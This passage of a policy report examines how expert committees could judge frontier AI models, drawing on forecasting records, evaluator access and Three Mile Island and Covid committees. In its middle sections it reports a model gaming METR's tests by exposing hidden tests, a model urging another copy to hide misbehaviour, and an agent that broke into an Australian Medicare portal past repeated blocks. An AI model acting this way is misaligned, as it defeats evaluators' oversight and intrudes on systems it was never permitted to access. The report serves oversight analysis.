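Discussion can also move members further in the direction they already favoured, an effect called group polarisation. The best-known early evidence is James Stoner's 1961 work on the "risky shift", in which people accepted greater risks after talking in a group. Lombardelli and colleagues describe two explanations. Members think of more arguments for the position most held at the start, and they take stronger positions to compare well with their peers. If every member of a committee leaned slightly towards approving a model, discussion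 could make them all more confident without any new evidence. Discussion could likewise lead members who leaned towards caution to impose a needless ban.

The psychologist Irving Janis argued in 1972 that members of close-knit groups suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. He called this groupthink and illustrated it with failures of US foreign policy such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Critics have since made the same charge against Britain's Covid advisers. The evidence is mixed. Janis started with decisions he knew had gone badly, so hindsight may have biased his analysis. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed ten historical decisions and found that faulty structure and procedure, such as the lack of an impartial leader, predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while close ties between members and outside threats did not. If that is right, governments can reduce the danger by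 changing how a committee works, without having to appoint members who don't know each other.

### Ways to protect independent judgement

The easiest remedy is for members to write down their estimates before they talk. The chair can then see how far apart they are, and a dissenter cannot switch to the majority's figure unnoticed. In experiments by Jay Hall, which Lombardelli and colleagues cite, the best groups on complex tasks were often those that agreed least at the start. To address the hidden-profile problem, members would also have to list any evidence the others might not have, because a number does not include the facts behind it.

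The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects expert judgments over several rounds. Experts submit anonymous estimates, a coordinator sends everyone a summary, often with reasons, and the experts revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a senior colleague. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi beat a simple average of people's first estimates and two in which it did worse. Delphi did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies and worse in one, but it had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. A committee could complete several rounds during a 30-day review, though probably not during an incident.

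Another approach gives more weight to better judges. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer questions whose answers the analyst knows. The analyst then weights each expert according to how often the truth fell within the ranges they gave and how narrow those ranges were. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies, using some of the known answers to set the weights and the rest to check them. On a measure that combined accuracy with precision, these weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights captured the truth somewhat more reliably.

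Performance weights may be less useful for frontier AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from its 2022 forecasting tournament that now have answers. Subject specialists and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. A committee that weighted its members by their accuracy on such questions would therefore have little reason to expect a better estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

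The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecaster, but it did no better than a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

### How well experts have forecast AI

Participants in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. When asked to forecast the timing, specialists had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

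LEAP's experts have made similar errors since. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three in total.

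Another question was about the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

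Forecasting may be another case. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat superforecasters on a standard test by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which disputes the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a February 2026 survey. By July the best AI systems had matched superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. They had not yet beaten them, so the prediction could still prove accurate.

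These examples may exaggerate the panel's bias, because underestimates of progress can be spotted sooner than overestimates. A forecast is clearly too low as soon as a model passes the predicted score, but nobody can be sure it was too high until the deadline arrives. Most of LEAP's deadlines are years away.

A survey with a fixed deadline avoids this problem. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what had happened by the end of that year. Most respondents expected rapid progress.

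| Subject | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

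The forecasts for research tasks and mathematics were nearly exact, and the one for software repairs was too high. The largest benchmark error was an underestimate on cybersecurity. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. These two underestimates would matter most to a regulator, who has more reason to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons than about mathematics.

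Some forecasters have erred in the opposite direction, expecting faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* described a rapid advance towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped to write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was.

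Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the previous 18 months and judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A regulatory committee could hardly adopt the leaders' forecasts on that basis, because the leaders have a commercial interest in being believed. It could start from the measured trend and ask its members to justify any departure from it.

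A committee should also consider earlier dates than the median forecast when acting late would cause serious harm. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2039. By these figures, a committee that prepared its safeguards for 2050 would have about a one-in-five chance of being at least eleven years late.

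## What a committee can find out about a frontier model

Even a committee of good forecasters needs evidence about the particular model it is judging. Nearly all of that evidence originates with the developer. Outsiders can check some of it, but the developer usually decides how much they see.

### From the developer's tests to the regulator

Developers test a model during training and again before release. Their staff choose the tests, the version of the model and the number of attempts. On release, the company usually publishes a system card, which summarises the test results, the known risks and the safeguards. Because the company writes the card, a regulator who reads only the card cannot tell what the company left out.

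Outside evaluators can check some of the company's claims. In June, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risks and described some internal incidents.

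METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says both sides informally understood the review to be about confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had accepted the same terms for its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies grant this kind of access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

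Government institutes have somewhat better access, though it too is voluntary. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

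Britain's AI Security Institute says that working with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models. Both accounts could be accurate if companies describe their methods in general terms and withhold the details.

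The institutes, or the officials above them, then decide who else sees the findings. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. According to De Mooy, the US administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed. A committee would therefore need the right to see unpublished findings from both the institutes and the developers.

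Evidence of incidents is the hardest for outsiders to get, because it is often in logs that only the company can search. According to Fortune (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents targeted a wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Elected officials have also had trouble getting logs. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the incidents it had disclosed in July. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had answered his questions without releasing the logs.

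### Why the measurements are uncertain

Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to tell how capable a model is. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. As in the 80% version that LEAP's experts forecast, a task's length is the time it takes a human expert, not the time the model runs. METR estimates the horizon by giving each model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

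GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
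|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The second interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

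The best scoring rule depends on what the committee wants to know. If it wants to know whether the model can do software work as instructed, cheating should count as a failure. But a model that finds hidden tests and extracts protected code is showing some of the skills it would need for a cyberattack, and counting those attempts as failures could hide a danger. If a regulation required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring but covered under either alternative. If the committee had not chosen its scoring rule beforehand, the developer and its critics would probably each argue for the one that suited them.

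METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR was relying more on the developer than it would have if its own measurement had worked.

Many tests also become useless as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, so it no longer shows which is more capable or by how much. METR's tasks have a similar limit because the longest take a person about a day. Any estimate that a model can do tasks that would take a person several days or weeks is therefore an extrapolation.

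Some models can detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious problems, because this suggested that the company would notice worse ones. But METR said it could become more worried about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to rule this out, and ordinary pre-release tests are not enough.

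A correct result can also go out of date. The developer may train the model further after a review, and De Mooy points out that this can change what the model can do while using very little computing power. Companies connect models to new tools and to one another. De Mooy argues that some risks arise only when several agents share information and act together, so reviewers who test each model alone would miss them. A committee therefore has to specify both which model it has approved and which changes would require a new test.

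### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long evidence can take to reach a government. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and opened non-public files. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent got around repeated blocks and wrote files to an internal server. Officials have found no evidence that it saw personal information.

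Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs that the company began after its agents hacked Hugging Face. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute first heard of the breach nine days after the email.

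OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the breach, then at least another 29 to report it by email. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that officials were still unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. An Australian committee reviewing a new OpenAI model in late August could have approved it without knowing that another of the company's models had broken into a government system.

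At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but that he now thought it better to warn people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. Few regulators could afford to repeat that search, even if they had the data.

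OpenAI has since reported at least one incident much faster. Kwon said real-time monitoring had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

### Staff who can check the evidence

Committee members could not interpret this evidence without specialist help. An evaluation expert would have to notice that a model had cheated, and a statistician would have to explain how little members could conclude from an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Security specialists would judge whether an agent that had escaped its test environment could do so again. It would take a biologist to tell whether the instructions for making anthrax that AISI's testers got from a chatbot would work. Lawyers would have to establish which records the committee could demand and which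 it could publish.

Some of the committee's evaluators need to be permanent staff. They can run the same test on successive models, score each model by the same rule, and repeat a test that gives a surprising result before members act on it. A committee that hires evaluators for each case would have to rebuild its knowledge of the tests every time, and might need the developer's permission to repeat one.

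Britain has gone further than the United States in building such a staff. AISI has at least 100 technical staff, and reports funding of £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The government also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports.

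CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts that at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI's search of its own records, at $500,000 a day, would use up the centre's annual budget in 20 days. The centre has also lost two directors. The government fired the first within days of hiring him in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*; AP).

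In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

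Pay makes recruitment difficult even for AISI, the better-funded institute. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some describe the job as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they do not plan to stay. Conflict-of-interest rules can add to the financial cost of joining. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was expected to reach $900 billion.

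### Whether outsiders can know enough

A sceptic could argue that outsiders will never know enough to decide, despite all the spending on institutes. The developer has watched the model throughout its training, has far more computing power and can pay the best researchers more.

This objection is weaker when the outsiders are looking for a danger than when they are trying to rule one out. AISI has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Outsiders can also work quickly. AISI recently broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, even if the testers know little about the model's training. A failed attack proves much less, because the testers may have lacked time or skill,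 or the model may have recognised the test. Committees can therefore justify many restrictions with limited access, but they need much more access to be confident that a model is safe.

One remedy is a law that entitles evaluators to the final model, a version without safeguards, the chain of thought and the incident logs, and lets them publish conclusions without the company's approval. METR and the government institutes have shown that developers can supply much of this material when they choose to, but neither the British nor the American arrangements oblige them to. The EU's scientific panel does have a legal right to seek information. The law would also have to cover later versions of the model, or evaluators would lose their guaranteed access after the first update.

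Governments could also embed evaluators in the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. These evaluators could watch a model's training, read the logs and ask staff about odd results. This would be closer than remote testing to the deep access METR says it needs. METR got some of that access in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI shared internal incidents with it, but OpenAI chose what to disclose. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare breach by 12 August, but under an agreement like METR's might have needed the company's permission to tell the Australian government. Embedded evaluators would be far more useful to a committee if they could report to it directly. But working every day among the people they check could make them less critical.

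A duty to report incidents needs fewer experts. California already has such a duty for critical incidents, and the Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the Medicare breach, Services Australia would have received the warning almost four weeks sooner. The duty would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner, so it works best alongside a requirement to monitor agents and keep their logs. It also has to cover unreleased models, which the AI Kill Switch Act probably would not. Governments need an office that reads such reports at once, since even a prompt email could have sat unread in the tip-off inbox.

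The last remedy changes who carries the burden of proof when the committee remains uncertain. If regulators carry it, a model goes on sale unless they show that it is dangerous, so a developer can gain by withholding evidence. If the developer carries it, the model stays off the market until the company shows that it is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against the company. Regulators already apply the second rule to new medicines, but neither the United States nor Britain had applied it to frontier models in general by late 2026. De Mooy wants models to be released by default when a review runs out of time, unless officials invoke a defined legal power and explain why.

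Shifting the burden of proof does not make the tests better. No developer could prove that a model will never cause serious harm, and a committee that demanded such proof would in effect ban every model. It could instead require evidence that independent testers repeated the main results, that cheating did not change the conclusion, and that the company searched its logs for incidents and reported what it found. To meet the first two requirements for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have needed a better test than METR had, and a committee would have had to decide whether to hold back the model until someone built one.

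## Emergency decisions: Three Mile Island and Covid-19

A committee that doubts a developer's evidence before a release can hold the model back and ask for more. In an emergency, people may die while a committee waits, so its members have to act on the information they have. Detailed records from the Three Mile Island accident and the Covid-19 pandemic show what committees knew, when they knew it and what they advised.

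### Three Mile Island on 30 March 1979

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March 1979. A pump stopped, and a relief valve opened and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators did not know it was still open. They also thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut the emergency supply. *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979) recounts that the operators took more than two hours to find the open valve. By then the core had lost much of its cooling water and the metal casings around the fuel had begun to burst.

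The five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had licensed the plant. It could recommend an evacuation, but only Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, could order one.

On Friday morning the plant's operators opened a vent to relieve a build-up of radioactive gas. A helicopter then measured 1,200 millirems of radiation per hour just above the exhaust stack. *Three Mile Island*, a history sponsored by the NRC (Walker, 2004), reports that this did not alarm the operators, because Thursday's releases had produced readings at least as high above the stack without worrying levels outside the site. At the site boundary, the reading was 14 millirems.

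NRC staff in Bethesda, Maryland, had meanwhile received a false report that the plant would vent gas continuously. One of them estimated that this would produce a ground-level radiation reading of 1,200 millirems per hour at the plant's north gate. At almost the same moment, a colleague in Harrisburg, the state capital, called to ask about a reading of 1,200 millirems. The staff assumed the reading came from outside the site and did not call the plant to check.

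Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, and the other senior staff agreed without dissent to recommend an evacuation. Denton could not reach the commissioners, so he had a subordinate, Harold Collins, call the state without their approval. At about 9:15 a.m. Collins advised the state's emergency director to evacuate people up to ten miles downwind, and the two agreed to start with five miles.

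The commissioners met about 15 minutes later in downtown Washington, with the Bethesda staff on a speakerphone. They did not know what had caused the release, how long it had lasted or how much radiation had reached the public. At least two of them thought for some time that Collins was at the plant or in a regional office. The chairman, Joseph Hendrie, said the governor's information was ambiguous and his own was non-existent. He compared the two of them to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

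Thornburgh then called Hendrie to ask whether Collins's advice had been justified or based on misinformation. Hendrie did not know. While they talked, each man received lower off-site readings. The NRC reported 20 to 25 millirems per hour from the air, and the state reported 1.5. Hendrie suggested that people living within five miles north-east of the plant stay indoors for a while. In effect, he had overruled his staff without a formal commission vote.

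The commissioners kept discussing evacuation without reaching a conclusion. Then one of them, Peter Bradford, asked what they would do if a friend with a pregnant wife and small children lived near the plant. They informally agreed that pregnant women and small children should leave if they reasonably could. Hendrie passed this on to Thornburgh shortly before noon, and at 12:30 p.m. the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 3,500 of them did. But around 144,000 people within 15 miles left during the crisis, roughly half of them that day.

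The commission made its most serious technical mistake over the weekend. Hydrogen had collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. Hendrie feared that radiation was splitting the cooling water and releasing oxygen, which could make the bubble explosive, and some of the experts his staff consulted thought this could happen within days. On Saturday he told reporters that people as far as 20 miles away might have to leave. But the bubble could not explode, because the water contained so much dissolved hydrogen that any free oxygen recombined with it. NRC engineers at the plant and outside specialists established this on Sunday, the day President Carter toured the site.

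### What the investigators recommended

Two weeks after the accident, Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its *Overview*, Kemeny's commission found a serious lack of communication among the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's staff in Bethesda, its field offices and the people at the plant. Kemeny's commission also doubted that the NRC's five commissioners, acting as a group, could manage an emergency, or even the agency itself.

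Much of the criticism concerned the NRC's everyday work. The commissioners were unsure of their role. They had handed most of their judicial work on licences to other boards, and they had applied the rules against discussing licensing cases with their staff more strictly than necessary. The Kemeny Commission also found weaknesses in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that reviewed licence applications. Its part-time members generally met once a month, had few staff and concentrated on their own specialties. In 1976 the panel recommended further study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the plant began commercial operation. NRC staff classed the matter as "generic", meaning that it affected many plants, which allowed them to license the plant two years later without resolving it.

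The NRC had also received a more specific warning. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut off emergency water while a relief valve was stuck open, much as operators at Three Mile Island later did. One NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get his superiors to take the incident seriously. A week before the accident, he finally went to two of the commissioners, who asked for an investigation.

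In its *Commission Recommendations*, Kemeny's group proposed replacing the NRC's five-member body with a single administrator from outside the agency. The president would appoint the administrator, with the Senate's consent, for a substantial term that did not coincide with the president's own. The administrator would be free to reorganise the agency, and a separate committee would monitor the results.

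The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin. In January 1980 his team also recommended a single administrator, and described the NRC as not so much badly managed as not managed at all. It calculated that if the relief line had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes, a substantial part of the fuel would have begun to melt. About half the core had in fact already melted, but engineers discovered this only in the mid-1980s, when they could examine the inside of the vessel. Neither the commissioners nor the investigators had known how bad the accident was.

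U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), the record of a joint hearing, shows that some members of Congress wanted to keep the commission. Senator Gary Hart did not want to lose the range of views that several commissioners provided. Representative Jonathan Bingham agreed with about 95% of the Kemeny report but thought the main problem was the staff, most of whom had come from the old Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

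Carter's Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 was a compromise. The five commissioners kept their powers to make policy, write rules and judge cases, but in an emergency at a licensed plant the chairman alone could now issue orders and advise the authorities and the public. The chairman had to keep the other commissioners informed as far as conditions allowed and give them a full report afterwards.

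### How much the committee was to blame

Bad information did more damage that Friday than collective decision-making. Senior staff quickly agreed on the mistaken call for evacuation and acted before the commissioners had met. A single administrator relying on the same staff might well have endorsed it. Carter, who knew something about reactors from his time in the Navy, told Hendrie that morning to err on the side of safety if the NRC was in doubt. The commissioners took longer, but they had better readings by the time they settled on their advice. They were partly lucky, since in a faster accident people could have received dangerous doses of radiation while they talked.

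Companies, like committees, can fail to act on warnings. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, wrote a memo that correctly explained the danger seen at Davis-Besse. Kemeny describes how the memo passed between divisions until two managers discussed it by a coffee machine and came away with opposite ideas of what they had agreed. The company did not send out new instructions until two weeks after the accident.

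Thornburgh, who decided alone, handled the evacuation question best. He had never heard of Collins and wanted to know whom Collins spoke for. He also weighed the danger of moving hospital patients and frightened families, which Denton later admitted he had not considered. But Thornburgh had advantages the commissioners lacked. The law clearly gave him the decision, and his own radiation experts had measurements from around the plant. The head of the state's radiation bureau, unable to reach Thornburgh's office by telephone, walked to the capitol to advise him in person.

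Still, the NRC's structure caused some of the confusion. Nobody had settled when the staff could speak for the agency, so Thornburgh received one recommendation from Collins, different advice from Hendrie within about an hour, and the commission's considered view more than an hour after that. The five members also took time to agree on advice that one person might have given sooner. Bradford's question gave them a useful middle course between a general evacuation and doing nothing, which is some evidence for Hart's view that diversity helps. But Pennsylvania's health secretary had separately given Thornburgh the same advice about pregnant women and small children.

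The 1980 plan addressed who speaks for the NRC, but it could not guarantee that the chairman would be well informed. In March 2011, after the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster in Japan, the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress that a pool of spent fuel had lost all its water. Later inspection showed that the pool still held water. Jaczko had been working from fragmentary reports, as Hendrie had in 1979. His fellow commissioners later complained that he had used emergency powers without clearly telling them.

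### Britain's scientific advisers in early 2020

An accident at a power plant can develop in hours, whereas the British government had several weeks' warning of Covid-19. Ministers made the decisions, and the government's main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel whose membership varied with the subject.

By 10 February 2020, SAGE's modelling group thought there was a "realistic probability" that the virus was already spreading steadily in Britain. Later that month, SAGE discussed a reasonable worst case in which 80% of the population caught the virus and 1% of those infected died, which implies more than 500,000 deaths. Yet on 10 March, SAGE still thought Britain was four to five weeks behind Italy. Three days later, it said that data reached its modellers five to seven days late and that there were more cases than it had thought.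 At the same meeting, its members agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. On 16 March, SAGE advised further social distancing as soon as possible. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked people that day to avoid unnecessary contact, and he ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

The advisers also underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. In mid-March they thought cases were doubling every five or six days, but later analyses put the doubling time at about three days. Infections grow about fivefold in a week if they double every three days (2^(7/3)), compared with about 2.2-fold if they double every six (2^(7/6)). A week of extra deliberation was therefore much more harmful than SAGE or ministers realised.

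In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on the government's main decisions. It described the response as "too little, too late" and February 2020 as a lost month. It concluded that if the government had introduced restrictions before 16 March, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. The report also cited modelling which estimated that starting the lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by about 23,000, or 48%.

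That figure is a model estimate that depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. A team at Imperial College London published a similar estimate in 2021, with a 95% range from roughly 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. Many people had begun to stay at home before the lockdown, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the order. The statistician Simon Wood has argued from death records that infections were already falling by 23 March. If he is right, an earlier order would have saved fewer lives than estimated. The inquiry did not claim that deaths over the whole pandemic would have fallen by 23,000, since some people spared in the spring might have caught the virus later.

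Both the advisers and the ministers were responsible for the delay. SAGE's picture of the epidemic was out of date until mid-March, and ministers took another week to impose a lockdown after SAGE called for urgent action. The inquiry praised SAGE for giving high-quality advice at great speed, but found that the advice was less useful because ministers had not stated clear objectives. Scientists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but they could not say whether preventing them justified closing schools and businesses. Ministers nevertheless claimed to be "following the science", which made it harder for the public to tell who was responsible for the decision.

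Separating advice from decisions can work only if decision-makers say what they want to achieve. A government that asked an AI panel whether a model was "safe", without saying how much risk it would accept, would repeat the mistake.

### Two vaccine decisions in December 2020

Nine months later, committees on both sides of the Atlantic made much faster decisions about vaccines. In the United States, the FDA's advisory panel of outside experts met on 10 December 2020 to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The panel voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. Some members who voted against thought there was too little evidence on 16- and 17-year-olds. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day.

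The panel could decide in a day because most of the work was already done. The FDA had said in June that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective, and in October it had asked for at least two months of follow-up on half the participants. Pfizer applied on 20 November, which gave FDA staff almost three weeks to analyse its data before the meeting. The trial had about 44,000 participants, randomly divided into two nearly equal groups. Eight people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group developed Covid-19 from a week after the second dose, which gives an effectiveness of about 1 − 8/162, or 95%. That was so far above the FDA's minimum that moderate errors in the data would not have changed the conclusion.

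Political pressure probably made little difference to the timing. On 11 December the White House chief of staff reportedly told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise the vaccine that day or resign, though Hahn disputed that account. The agency was already expected to act by the following morning. A well-organised process could have been quicker without being less careful. Britain's medicines regulator, which had been reviewing data as they arrived, had authorised the same vaccine on 2 December.

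Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation faced a harder question, because the evidence was incomplete. Participants in the Pfizer trial had received two doses three weeks apart. In late December, with infections rising and vaccine scarce, the committee advised giving as many people as possible a first dose and delaying the second for up to 12 weeks. Britain's four chief medical officers backed the plan. Pfizer replied that it had no data showing that protection from one dose lasted beyond three weeks, and in January the FDA called such changes premature.

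The committee could decide without knowing exactly how well a single dose worked. Suppose there are enough doses to give 1 million people two each or 2 million people one each. If two doses are 95% effective, the first plan protects 950,000 people. The second plan protects more if one dose is more than 47.5% effective and its protection lasts until the next dose. From cases in the trial between 15 and 21 days after the first dose, the committee estimated that one dose was 89% effective, with a 95% interval from 52% to 97%. Even the bottom of that range was above the 47.5% threshold. But Britain was vaccinating its most vulnerable people first, so the extra doses went to people at somewhat lower risk, which raises the threshold a little. The trial also could not show how long protection from one dose lasted, so the committee relied on general knowledge of how vaccines work and on trials of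 the AstraZeneca vaccine, in which some participants had waited longer for their second dose.

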